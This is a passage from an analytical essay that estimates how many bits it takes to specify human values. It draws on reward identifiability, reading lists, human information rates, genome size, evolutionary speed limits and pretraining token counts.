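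Even the behavior of someone who never makes a systematic mistake doesn't fully determine their values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out, for several kinds of data, which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. For example, adding a reward for entering a room and subtracting the same amount, adjusted for delay, for leaving it doesn't change an agent's best behavior, so observing that behavior can't reveal whether the reward function includes these terms.

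The type of data matters because perfectly accurate comparisons reveal only the order of a person's preferences, while noisy comparisons can reveal their strength. For example, if a person picks A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time, the standard model of noise implies that they see twice as large a gap between A and C as between A and B. This works only if the model of noise is right, but *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of human behavior are known to be wrong in most applications.

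Skalse and colleagues call the remaining ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. N therefore shouldn't include bits that only separate equivalent reward functions. But the intended use can change. For example, a button might lead to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and someone's behavior might show that pressing it is worth 5 points on average. A could be worth 10 points and B nothing, or A could be worth −100 and B 110. The difference doesn't matter until the button starts to produce A every time. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version: for many kinds of data, the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the environment responds differently than in training. The proof assumes that rewards may depend on what an action leads to, as they do in this example. An AI that changes the world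 a great deal therefore needs more bits about values than one that works in familiar conditions.

### The weight of the acceptable goals

Any acceptable goal will do for developers, so a more suitable measure is −log₂ of the prior probability of an acceptable goal, meaning its probability before the training in question. If that probability is one in a million, N is about 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million. With a prior that makes it one in a trillion, N is about 40 bits, and with one that makes it one in eight, N is 3 bits.

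This measure can be far smaller than the complexity of any particular goal. Suppose a goal is a string of 1,000 bits, all strings are equally likely, and 2^900 of the 2^1,000 strings are acceptable. Then N is 100 bits, though most of the acceptable goals take close to 1,000 bits to write out. The measure can also be compared directly with the information training supplies, because evidence that eliminates all but 1/2^k of the prior weight can increase the acceptable share by a factor of at most 2^k. For example, 10 bits of evidence can raise a share of one in a million to at most about one in a thousand.

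When the prior favors simple goals in the way Kolmogorov complexity suggests, the measure almost equals the complexity of the simplest acceptable goal. Levin proved that, up to small corrections, −log₂ of a set's weight under the prior equals the complexity of its simplest member for any set that a natural or artificial process could produce, even if the set also contains a vast number of complicated goals. In the example with 1,000-bit strings, this means that some acceptable goal has a description of little more than 100 bits. The exceptions, which he calls "exotic" sets, contain a lot of information about which programs eventually stop, a question no program can answer in general. His theorem doesn't imply that anyone could find the simple goal.

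The prior that matters for AI is how often real training would produce each goal if developers repeated it many times without the signal they want to evaluate. Nobody can write this prior down. Developers could estimate the share of models with acceptable goals by training many models and checking each one, but 100 runs can't reliably detect a share much below one in 100, which corresponds to about 7 bits. They would also need a reliable way to check a model's goals.

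Such a check has its own complexity. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) defines a specification as a program that takes any system and returns whether it is acceptable, and measures the specification's complexity by the length of the shortest such program. That complexity can be much larger than the complexity of an acceptable system. A program that recognizes every painting someone likes must contain their taste, but if they like a blank canvas, one acceptable painting is very simple. The paper mentions a conjecture that many tasks would need more than a million lines of code to specify, and notes that the EU's AI Act runs to 144 pages and is still far from a formal specification. Developers may need the larger number of bits to verify a system's values, even if training needs only the smaller number.

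*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) counts the bits that people and AI systems must exchange before they agree closely enough across a set of tasks. In its model, this number can grow exponentially with the size of the task space. It also depends on what each side knows at the start and how they communicate, so a large number doesn't mean that human values take many bits to describe.

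### Which uses of the phrase are well defined

The claim that "human values take N bits" is well defined only when the speaker names the machine, the starting data, the computing budget, the distortion measure and its limit, and whose values are in question. Even then, N can't be computed exactly.

Some looser claims are also meaningful. Someone who claims that values take at least a billion bits to specify from a blank machine doesn't have to say whether the machine runs Java or LISP. But a claim about a 50-bit pointer is meaningless unless the speaker names the exact model and how it receives the pointer. "The acceptable goals are one in a million" is well defined once the speaker names the prior and the test for acceptability. Someone who says "the system has 95% of human values" has to explain whether the percentage is of the bytes in a specification or of the value that would result.

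A workable target for comparing bits needed with bits supplied is the set of ordinary judgments about right and wrong that most people share today. The estimate can assume a computing budget that a large developer could afford, and it should be made separately for the blank machine and the pretrained model. A reasonable tolerated error is 1% of those judgments, provided that no error would be catastrophic when a powerful system acts on it. The 1% is a judgment call, but the table of 1,000 answers suggests that choosing 5% instead would change N by less than a factor of two. Ruling out catastrophic errors could change N much more, because the effect depends on how fragile human values are.

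## Estimating the bits from books and human lifetimes

How much people read or experience while learning to treat each other acceptably is a rough guide to N. An estimate can start from the books a capable newcomer would have to read, or from everything a person takes in while growing up.

### Reading lists

In *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Dearnaley bases three estimates on books. He asks how much information about people an AI would need from its developers before they could reasonably trust it to, say, cure cancer. It would need to understand that people want a cure and which downsides they would accept to get it, and it would have to avoid killing everyone in the process, but it wouldn't need to know the cure in advance. He assumes it would keep learning about human values, since a complete account of them in any usable form might be vast.

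His lowest figure comes from zoos. Keepers care for and often breed other species using books, lectures and the experience of earlier keepers, some of whose animals died. Dearnaley would be fairly confident in a human-level AI's ability to do this, at least for one species, if it had absorbed ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine. He estimates these 20 books at about 100 megabytes, or a gigabyte with plenty of illustrations. The standard is low, since zoo animals don't live especially well and some species barely breed in captivity. He still considers it far better than extinction, as long as the AI is trying to improve, because humans, unlike zoo animals, can explain what is wrong.

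Dearnaley reaches a similar figure for parenting by a looser argument. A handful of good parenting books, about 10 megabytes, can noticeably change how people raise children, so he guesses that parenting involves about 100 megabytes in total. He also guesses that parents learn more of this information than they inherit, because people with bad parents often become bad parents. This is weak evidence, since most children get their genes and their upbringing from the same people.

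For the high end, he imagines a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, including medicine, ergonomics, sociology and ecology. These 10,000 books come to about 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with illustrations. His range is therefore 10^8 to 10^12 bytes.

The same lists contain much less information than this. A full page of text has about 500 words, or 3,000 characters with spaces, so a 1,000-page book has about 3 million characters. Computers usually store English at one byte per character, which makes 3 megabytes per book, while Dearnaley's totals imply 5 to 10. English is also very predictable, so it can be compressed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses an estimate of about one bit per character, an eighth of the usual storage size. Dearnaley ignores compression because he expects it to change the total by less than a factor of ten. That is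 correct, but compression and the smaller page size together lower his zookeeping figure by a factor of 13 and his library figure by a factor of 27.

| Reading list | Dearnaley's figure in bytes | The same figure in bits | Text only, at one bit per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine | 10^8 | 8 × 10^8 | 6 × 10^7 bits |
| What a good parent knows | 10^8 | 8 × 10^8 | 10^8 bits |
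| 100 books on each of 100 subjects | 10^11 | 8 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^10 bits |
| The same library with illustrations | 10^12 | 8 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^10 bits |

The last column leaves out the illustrations because most of the data in a photograph of a bandaged arm, for example, describes things like the lighting and the color of the sleeve.

### What the reader already knows

These books help only a reader who already understands the language and knows a lot about people. A parenting manual might recommend comforting a frightened child without explaining what fear is. Human parents can imagine how the child feels, and Dearnaley gives his AI a language model for the same purpose. Developers would ask the model how happy a person would be in certain conditions and what they would complain about most, then collect statistics from many answers. His estimate does not count the bits in the language model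 or in a copy of much of the internet.

But if information on the internet doesn't count toward what developers must supply, neither does most of what the manuals contain, and developers only have to indicate which texts to trust. Dearnaley comes close to this conclusion when he suggests supplying most of the material as a bibliography. Picking one book out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, so a list of 20 books takes about 540 bits and a list of 10,000 takes about 270,000. His range of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes fits a reader who understands language and ordinary human reactions but has read nothing about the subjects on the list.

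Dearnaley also considers a reader who doesn't share human nature. He imagines humans finding the remains of an extinct alien civilization, including its books, videos and internet, and trying to raise a new generation of alien children. They have no instinct for what these children feel, so they consult translated parenting books and a language model trained on alien text. Dearnaley puts the chance of an early disaster, such as poisoning the first group of children, at under 10%, and thinks it more likely than not that the humans would soon do better than abusive alien parents. These estimates are intuitions, but if he is right, recorded material can supply both parenting advice and the background knowledge needed to use it.

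### What a person takes in while growing up

An ordinary 18-year-old shares most adults' basic judgments about right and wrong. Everything behind those judgments that they didn't inherit came through their senses, so the amount of information they took in limits how much they can have learned about values.

Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. They base this on how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters per word. At one bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

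Slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because people also memorize information slowly. In one record, a competitor studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. Specifying the cube's position takes about 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits per second. A memory champion studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and later recalled the order, taking in 226 bits, or 18 per second. Another memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, about 5 bits per second.

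Eighteen years of 16 waking hours a day are about 380 million seconds. At 10 bits per second, a person takes in 3.8 billion bits by adulthood, or about half a gigabyte. Zheng and Meister assume 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years, which gives about 30 billion bits, or under 4 gigabytes.

### Objections to 10 bits per second

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the figure for conscious tasks and memories, but told Zimmer (2024), who covered the study for *The New York Times*, that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that describing 14 joint groups, with ten possible positions each, ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second. That calculation treats every posture as independent of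 the one a tenth of a second earlier, so it repeats the mistake of counting eight bits for each typed character. In any case, the signals that keep people balanced have little to do with right and wrong.

Reading and speech are a more relevant problem. Zheng and Meister's own table lists reading English at 28 to 45 bits per second, speech at 39, and listening at about 13. Part of the gap depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and 13 for the words. The lower rate is probably better for estimating learning about values, because a parent's words matter more than exactly how they sounded. Even 40 bits per second throughout childhood would supply only about 15 billion bits.

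Unconscious learning could raise the figure much more. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in roughly 100 million times as much information as people use. To argue that little of the rest is stored, they cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world where edges covered a 40-degree range of angles instead of 180, and learning that takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But the experiment covers only one simple visual statistic. A child who picks up what contempt looks like, or how long a polite pause lasts, may be learning many such regularities without being able to report any of them. If the brain retained even a millionth of a billion bits per second, that would be 1,000 bits per second, and the figure for a childhood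 would be 100 times too low. Zheng and Meister answer that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how this would happen.

The low rate may also reflect how much people already have in common. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, argues that a few words can call up a lot of knowledge when speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation. When a parent tells a four-year-old "that was unkind", the sentence carries about 15 bits at one bit per character. It teaches something only because the child already knows what happened and how the other child reacted. Ten bits per second may therefore be enough for children but far too little for a learner without that background. Jiang also points out that measurements of behavior can't rule out faster internal thought.

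### How much of it concerns values

Most of what children take in is not about morality. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* analyzed about 51,000 observations from recordings of 542 people's everyday conversations and found moral content in 4.7% of the samples. People had guessed that 21.5% of their interactions touched on morality. If 4.7% of a childhood's 3.8 billion bits concerned morality, the total would be about 180 million bits. The total would be lower still because parents say "share your toys" far more often than children need to hear it to understand it, and because the record-holders were concentrating as hard as they could, which nobody does for 16 hours a day.

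On the other hand, people also learn about values from evidence other than moral talk. A child who sees a friend cry over a broken toy learns something about what people value, even if nobody mentions right or wrong. The 180 million bits are therefore a rough figure for explicit moral teaching, not a minimum or a maximum.

Fairly small amounts of talk seem to contain usable moral information. In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected about a million utterances from conversations between caretakers and children aged one to six. They gave the morally relevant parts to models with no prior moral knowledge, which could then predict people's judgments about new situations, such as taking care of a pet. Assuming five words per utterance and one bit per character, the whole collection contains only about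 25 million bits. But the researchers helped the models by picking out moral language with a dictionary of about 2,000 words and people's ratings of 1,371 utterances. The test also covered only broad categories such as care and fairness, much less than the full set of ordinary moral judgments.

### Facts, values and units

The easiest way to inflate these estimates is to count facts about how to help people as values. A doctor and a poisoner can both use the dose at which a painkiller damages the liver, so knowing it doesn't separate good goals from bad ones, whereas "Don't operate on a patient who refuses" does. One test is whether someone with the opposite goal would find the sentence equally useful. If so, it shouldn't count as information about values. Dearnaley makes a similar distinction when he says that developers needn't tell the AI how to cure cancer, but his library is full of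 medicine and other expert knowledge that shouldn't count under this test.

The library also contains more than anyone could learn. At 10 bits per second, taking in its 30 billion bits would require about 95 years without sleep. People who have read almost none of it still know that they shouldn't kill their neighbors or lie to their friends. The 20 zookeeping and veterinary books would take about 100 days at 16 hours a day, so their size is a more plausible estimate of how much information is needed.

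Confusing bytes with bits causes an eightfold error. Dearnaley writes "Gb" and "Mb", which normally mean gigabits and megabits, but his final range is in bytes. A reader who takes his 10^12 bytes for bits would think that a training signal of 10^12 bits matches his figure, when the signal is only an eighth as large. Dearnaley then compares human values to a phone number with between a hundred million and a trillion digits, although a byte holds about 2.4 decimal digits.

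### The range in bits

Taken literally, Dearnaley's range is about 10^9 to 10^13 bits. A better range for ordinary judgments about right and wrong is 10^8 to 10^10 bits. The low end is close to the compressed size of the zookeeping or parenting books and to the 180 million bits of moral talk in a childhood. The high end is roughly everything a child takes in, assuming a rate between those for typing and reading. This range excludes most of the expert library, and its high end would be too low if unconscious learning supplied much more than Zheng and Meister believe.

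This range covers what a learner must add to a substantial starting point, either a general understanding of language and people or what a human newborn inherits. For a machine that starts with neither, N also includes the information in that starting point.

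## Using the genome and natural selection as a limit

Newborns have drives, such as hunger and a need for comfort, and brains that learn some things more easily than others. People inherit the instructions for building these in their genome, their complete set of DNA. The size of the genome therefore limits how much information the inborn part of human values can contain, at least for a reader who can work out what the genome builds.

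DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, so each position stores at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, so it stores at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Dearnaley uses the genome as a limit in his post on the complexity of human values. He imagines giving a computer with almost unlimited power the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed people, some basic biochemistry and some facts about the Earth. The computer could simulate whole societies and run experiments on them to determine what people value to any precision. He puts the input at about 10 gigabytes, or 80 billion bits, but thinks this may be 10 or 100 times too high. Most of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins probably has little to do with values, and some of the rest is predictable from the fact that it builds a viable, intelligent species. History and social context would add to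 the total. Because nobody could run such a simulation, he based his practical estimate on books.

### How much of the genome selection maintains

Much of the genome can change without affecting how well a person survives and reproduces. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, report that at least 7% is under purifying selection, which means that small changes there tend to leave a person with fewer surviving offspring. They put the whole genome at about 700 megabytes, so 7% is 49 megabytes, or about 400 million bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, cite a figure below 15%, which would be under 900 million bits.

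Both papers warn against counting sites in this way, so these numbers can't reliably be used as a tighter upper limit. The count can overestimate the information because different sequences often do the same job. For example, three consecutive bases could store 6 bits, but in a gene they specify one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, which takes only about 4.4 bits.

Interactions between genes can inflate the count much more. Peck and Waxman describe a standard model in which the effect of every base depends on all the others. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million bases and evolves until no single change would improve it. This takes only about 17 mutations, or about one per 300,000 bases. Any further change to a single base would then be harmful, so the count gives 10 million bits, even though nearly the whole sequence is still random. Real genes also interact, but less than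 in this model.

The count can also be too low, because selection can act too weakly on each site to be detected. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depended on 1,000 sites. Selection made the better version of each site only slightly more common, which amounts to 0.088 bits per site, or 88 bits across all 1,000. Regions of the genome that appear free of selection could therefore contain a lot of information in total. So 400 million bits is a reasonable guess at what selection maintains, but the only firm ceiling is the 6 billion bits of the whole genome.

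### How fast selection adds information

The speed of evolution might give a tighter limit. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a result he first published in 1995. He measures the information genes express in observable traits. If a species goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, it gains one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit.

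Worden's limit is about log₂(m/2) bits per generation, where m is the average number of offspring per pair. In a stable population, two of those offspring reproduce, so m/2 measures how strong selection can be. Four offspring per pair allow 1 bit per generation, and 16 allow 3 bits. All traits, including digestion and disease resistance, share this amount, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation.

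Suppose the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated 7 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes, over the 280,000 generations since then. That is less than the text of a short book, and it would have to cover every inherited difference that selection produced, from upright walking to language.

Worden draws a similar conclusion about the brain. He estimates that animals with brains have gone through 100 million generations and assumes that a tenth of a bit per generation went into brain design. That gives 10 million bits for any animal brain, or a little over a megabyte. The human brain's rapid growth took only about 2 million years, or 80,000 generations of 25 years. (Worden writes 10,000, which would make each generation 200 years long.) Even if all selection in that time had gone into the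 brain at a full bit per generation, it would have added less than 1% to his total. He infers that human brains are mostly larger versions of a design that other primates share.

### MacKay's reply and Worden's rejoinder

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that sexual reproduction allows much faster progress. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good bits. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. With mutation as the only source of variety, the population gains about 1 bit per generation. If parents also combine their genomes (recombination), the population can gain about √G bits per generation.

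Suppose G is 100 million and the bits start out random. A genome's number of good bits typically differs from the average by about 5,000, and the surviving half averages about 4,000 more than the whole population did. Recombination reshuffles the survivors' genomes, so their children vary about as much as the previous generation did, and selection can repeat the gain. Without recombination, each child is nearly a copy of its one parent, so selection has much less variation to work on.

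MacKay measures gain in good positions, not in information in the entropy sense. Adding 4,000 good positions to 50 million raises their proportion from 50% to 50.004%, a gain of about half a bit of information. The information grows with the square of this shift, so 100 generations at the same pace would yield about 4,600 bits, or an average of 46 per generation. MacKay's population therefore breaks the one-bit limit, though by less than √G suggests.

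In his rejoinder, Worden objects that MacKay's measure has no biological meaning, because only a privileged observer could tell which bits are good, and because it doesn't refer to the animal's traits. He also rejects the assumption that good bits simply add up. A protein works only if it folds correctly, which depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails. In such cases fitness is more like a product than a sum, because one factor of zero makes the whole product zero.

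He gives the example of a new trait that takes 40 bits and increases fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits at once is about one in a trillion, so the trait has to evolve in stages, such as ten stages of 4 bits that each increase fitness by 2%. One individual in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage those bits take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation.

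This example doesn't answer MacKay, because it follows one trait at a time. With recombination, a hundred unrelated traits could spread through the same population together, and at Worden's own rate they would add 3 bits per generation. Worden's point about products is also weaker than it looks. When Hledík and colleagues multiplied the effects instead of adding them in their simulation with 1,000 sites, weak selection still maintained information efficiently. Worden is right that some genes work only in specific combinations, and MacKay's model fails for those genes. But Hledík and colleagues note that real traits commonly depend on many small, separate genetic effects. Worden concedes that his 1995 argument was not a rigorous proof.

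### The general bound

Hledík and colleagues prove a bound that covers both kinds of reproduction. They define information as the KL divergence between two distributions: the populations that could result from evolution with selection, and those that could result from chance alone. If selection fixes one particular base at each of 50 sites, for example, it adds 100 bits. Their bound on the information gained in one generation is

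ΔD ≤ k × P × C

where

- P is the population size.
- k is 1 for asexual reproduction, and 2 when every child has two parents and selection acts on both.
- C is the expected cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies. For any one state of the population, it equals Σ x log₂(w) × w, summed over the genotypes, where x is the share of the population with a genotype and w is that genotype's fitness divided by the average.

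If half the population has twice the average number of offspring and the other half has none, C is 1 bit. If half has 10% more than average and half has 10% less, C is only about 0.007 bits. But in a sexual population of 10,000, the bound is 20,000 times C, so even this mild selection could add about 140 bits per generation.

The factor P distinguishes this bound from the older ones. Suppose one animal in a population of 1,000 carries a new gene. If selection lets only that animal reproduce, every member of the next generation has the gene. This adds about 10 bits of information, since the gene had one chance in 1,000 of taking over by luck, and it also requires about 10 bits of selection. If the gene gives a slight advantage, its spread depends mostly on chance, and selection only shifts the odds. This adds less information but requires far less selection per bit. Earlier derivations ignored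 chance, so they covered only the first case.

As an example, Hledík and colleagues take a population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits, which allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, about a million generations could add 600 million bits, or 10% of the genome's capacity. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some reversed earlier changes.

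The estimate of what selection could have added since the split from chimpanzees depends heavily on which limit applies.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Most that 280,000 generations could add |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, four offspring per pair | 1 | 280,000 bits (35 kilobytes) |
| Hledík and colleagues, with the values in their illustration | 600 | 170 million bits (21 megabytes) |
| MacKay's model, applied to the whole genome | about 77,000 | 6 billion bits (750 megabytes) |

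In the last row, the genome would be full after about 77,000 generations, so the rate is no longer the limit. The middle row probably gives the best maximum, since it is based on a proof and doesn't assume that all good bits add up. The actual amount may be much closer to 35 kilobytes.

None of these figures is an estimate of N, because they all start from the genome of our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Hunger, fear and attachment to one's young are much older than that ancestor, so the 35 kilobytes don't include them. A description of inborn human drives for a blank machine has to include them.

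### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Selection also has to remove harmful mutations, and this could limit the total information in a genome however long evolution lasts. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate that limit for mammals.

Yudkowsky started from the principle of "one mutation, one death". A very harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while one that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 people before it causes a death. Each harmful mutation therefore causes one death on average, so maintaining an unimportant base takes as much selection as maintaining an important one. Copying errors in mammals affect about one base in 100 million per generation. He reasoned that if selection supplies about 1 bit per generation, it can maintain no more than about 100 million meaningful bases. At 2 bits each, that is 200 million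 bits, or 25 megabytes.

To check this, he wrote a program that simulated a sexually reproducing population in which each pair had four children and the fitter half survived. The results didn't match. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could support grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At a rate of one in 100 million, the inverse square is 10^16 bases, over 3 million times the size of the human genome. Yudkowsky added a note saying that his calculation had failed and advised readers not to cite it. He still believed that evolution gains information slowly, since species don't visibly gain thousands of bits per generation.

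A summary on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, explains the error. A mutation may cause a death, but that death can remove many other mutations too. If people carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, and the number varies by about 100 from person to person, the half that reproduces carries roughly 100 fewer than the half that doesn't. Selection can then remove dozens of mutations per survivor each generation.

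Watkins derived the same inverse-square rule mathematically in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. He imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding flies and releasing them. A colleague outside catches one and reads the message in its genome. The capacity of this channel is the most information that selection can put into a genome. For asexual flies, it is roughly the logarithm of the population size divided by the mutation rate, far lower than for sexual flies.

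Watkins's result applies only to populations of at least a quarter of the inverse mutation rate. For humans that is 25 million, and ancestral populations were much smaller. Hledík and colleagues suggest a limit for smaller populations that scales with population size divided by mutation rate. For 10,000 people this is about 10^12 bits, more than 100 times what the genome can hold. Strong selection, interactions between genes and genes that people inherit together would all lower this limit, but nobody knows by how much. The need to repair mutations therefore sets no reliable limit below 6 billion bits. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish that the true figure is under 25 megabytes, though it could be.

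### Chance also shaped human drives

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a problem that affects every estimate based on selection. He imagined a program whose programmer can choose at most K bits of the code, while the rest are either random or computed from earlier bits. Every bit may still affect what the program does, and reproducing the program exactly might take far more than K bits.

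The same is true of human drives. Selection may have needed only a few bits to favor ancestors who cared for their children, but the particular form of that care depends on accidents that selection never corrected. People care about the drives they have, and would not accept just any others that would have served their ancestors equally well, so the bits from selection are the wrong measure of the inborn part of N. A full description of these drives can contain much more information than selection supplied, and only the whole genome limits it.

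### Genes as generators of values

The genome specifies how a fertilized egg develops, but not an adult's opinions, which also depend on the person's body, family and culture. The limit therefore applies only to what people inherit.

Wentworth accepts this but thinks the inherited part is still the important one. In his talk on alignment, he argued from the size of the genome that the generators of human values that people can't learn from their surroundings are, in one commenter's summary, no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector. The commenter asked whether this contradicts the premise that human values are complex. Wentworth answered that the values are complex, but that fairly simple generators could produce them from a large amount of experience. In principle, an AI with the same generators and similar experience should arrive at human values, to within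 the normal variation among people raised in similar environments.

Other commenters doubted that the genome is the right limit. One argued that genes alone don't explain why people today have different values from people in the Stone Age. Responding to a similar objection about culture, Wentworth said that cultural values come from the environment, like everything else people learn, so an AI could learn them from data about that culture. This is consistent, but then the information people get from experience also counts toward N, and it may make up most of N.

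Wentworth had also left out genes that build basic biology, such as those that people share with plants. A commenter objected that thyroid disorders change people's moods and therefore the values they express, and that people who felt no pain or went through adolescence in two days would probably want different things. If so, nearly any gene could affect values slightly. The number of these small effects that developers can ignore depends on how much error they can tolerate.

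In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, a post that criticizes theories of learned values with evidence from behavior genetics, a reader guesses that describing the brain's inborn reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and that describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. At 40 characters per line and one bit per character, 5,000 lines come to 200,000 bits, and a million to a billion lines come to between 40 million and 40 billion bits. The range for adults overlaps with the estimates from books and childhoods.

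### Whether genes can refer to learned concepts

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, gives a reason to expect the inborn part to be simple. Suppose developers want an AI to value trees. After training, the AI will probably have a concept of a tree, but the developers can't know in advance where it will form or how the network will encode it, so they can't write a program beforehand that detects it. A similar problem applies to genes. A child learns the concept of death, and it forms at no predictable place in the brain, so Turner infers that genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. He says the same of thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or social status.

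Genes can specify circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. On this view, an inborn detector for cute faces is possible. Turner concludes that genes supply fairly simple reward circuits and learning rules, from which complicated values develop through experience.

One objection is that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone, so genes could specify the location. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind are organized very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit at a fixed location, people born blind would lack an important cause of that caring. He initially put the probability that evolution found some other way to detect such thoughts at under 4%. He later put the probability that genes can detect several interesting kinds of thought at 8%, then lowered it to 3%.

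Commenters proposed ways around the problem. One pointed out that animals regulated hunger, temperature and reproduction long before they had complex brains, so genes could attach goals to signals from these older systems, and the brain would learn which things in the world satisfy those goals. Turner agreed that this was possible but didn't see how it would make love for family much easier to specify.

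Another commenter described proxy matching, in which a simple inborn detector responds to roughly the right things at a critical stage of learning and the brain then builds a much better concept around them. In imprinting, for example, a young bird attaches itself to a large moving object soon after hatching, usually its mother. The detector can be crude because it only has to distinguish the mother from other things around the nest. Predictably, it sometimes fails, and birds attach themselves to people.

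Proxy matching would let genes influence complicated values with very little information. It therefore supports Turner's conclusion that the inborn part is simple, even if it undermines his claim that genes can't access learned concepts. Evidence that values are partly heritable doesn't settle the dispute, because genes could affect values by changing how people learn. Heritability also concerns differences between people, whereas most of the ordinary judgments N has to cover are shared.

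### Adding the genome to a childhood

The genome limits how much information a newborn starts with, which must be added to the estimate from childhood experience. Adding its 6 billion bits to the 3.8 billion from 18 years at 10 bits per second gives about 10 billion bits, or about 20 billion at the faster rates for reading. This is a rough upper estimate of N for a machine that starts with no knowledge of people and has enough computing power to work out how a person develops. The machine would also need a description of a living cell and the chemistry that turns DNA into a body.

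The genome's share of this total is probably far too large, since much of the genome has no detectable function and much of the rest builds organs that have little influence on values. If the inborn part is closer to 200,000 bits, N depends almost entirely on what people learn.

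## Counting the information about values in pretraining text

A machine with no knowledge of people needs up to about 20 billion bits to specify ordinary human values, according to the rough estimate based on the information in the genome and a childhood. Language models learn most of what they know about people in pretraining. The number of training tokens is often public and the bits in each are easy to estimate, but nobody has measured what share of those bits concerns values.

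### Tokens times bits per token

Training sets have grown fast. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its V4 models in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger one, V4-Pro.

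The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how many bits of information each token of pretraining text supplies. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) uses about 100,000 different tokens, so specifying one takes about 16 bits for a model with no knowledge of language. A model that knows how common each token is needs about 11 bits, and one that can also use the preceding text needs only about 3. Ord thinks the 3-bit figure applies for most of training. At that rate, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens supply about 10^14 bits.

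In an online discussion, Dearnaley gave a figure ten times larger, equating 30 trillion tokens with about 10^15 bits. That is 33 bits per token, twice what it takes to pick a token without any context and close to the 32 bits that a four-character token takes up on a disk. The size on disk includes everything a good reader could have guessed, such as the "u" after a "q", so Ord's figure is the better one to compare with N. Dearnaley was only arguing that the text contains more information than a network can store, and Ord's smaller figure supports that too.

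Even 3 bits per token is an upper bound on what a model can learn. If a sentence begins "On Saturday we went to the", no amount of training will let the model know whether the next word is "beach" or "park". Its uncertainty adds to the loss, but seeing the actual word teaches it very little about anything else. Ord similarly considers the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards to be of very limited value.

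### How much a model can store

Ord checked his figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4. He assumed about 10^12 parameters (weights) containing 3 × 10^13 bits, and 10^13 training tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The close match surprised him. But he counted 30 bits per parameter, roughly the space a 32-bit number takes up in a file, and a network may not be able to use all of that space.

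*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measures how much information language models can store. The researchers trained models on random strings, in which each token is chosen independently from a fixed set. These strings contain a known number of bits and no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the model's predictions. If 100 million bits of random strings can be encoded in 75 million, the model has stored 25 million. They repeated this with larger datasets until the stored amount stopped growing.

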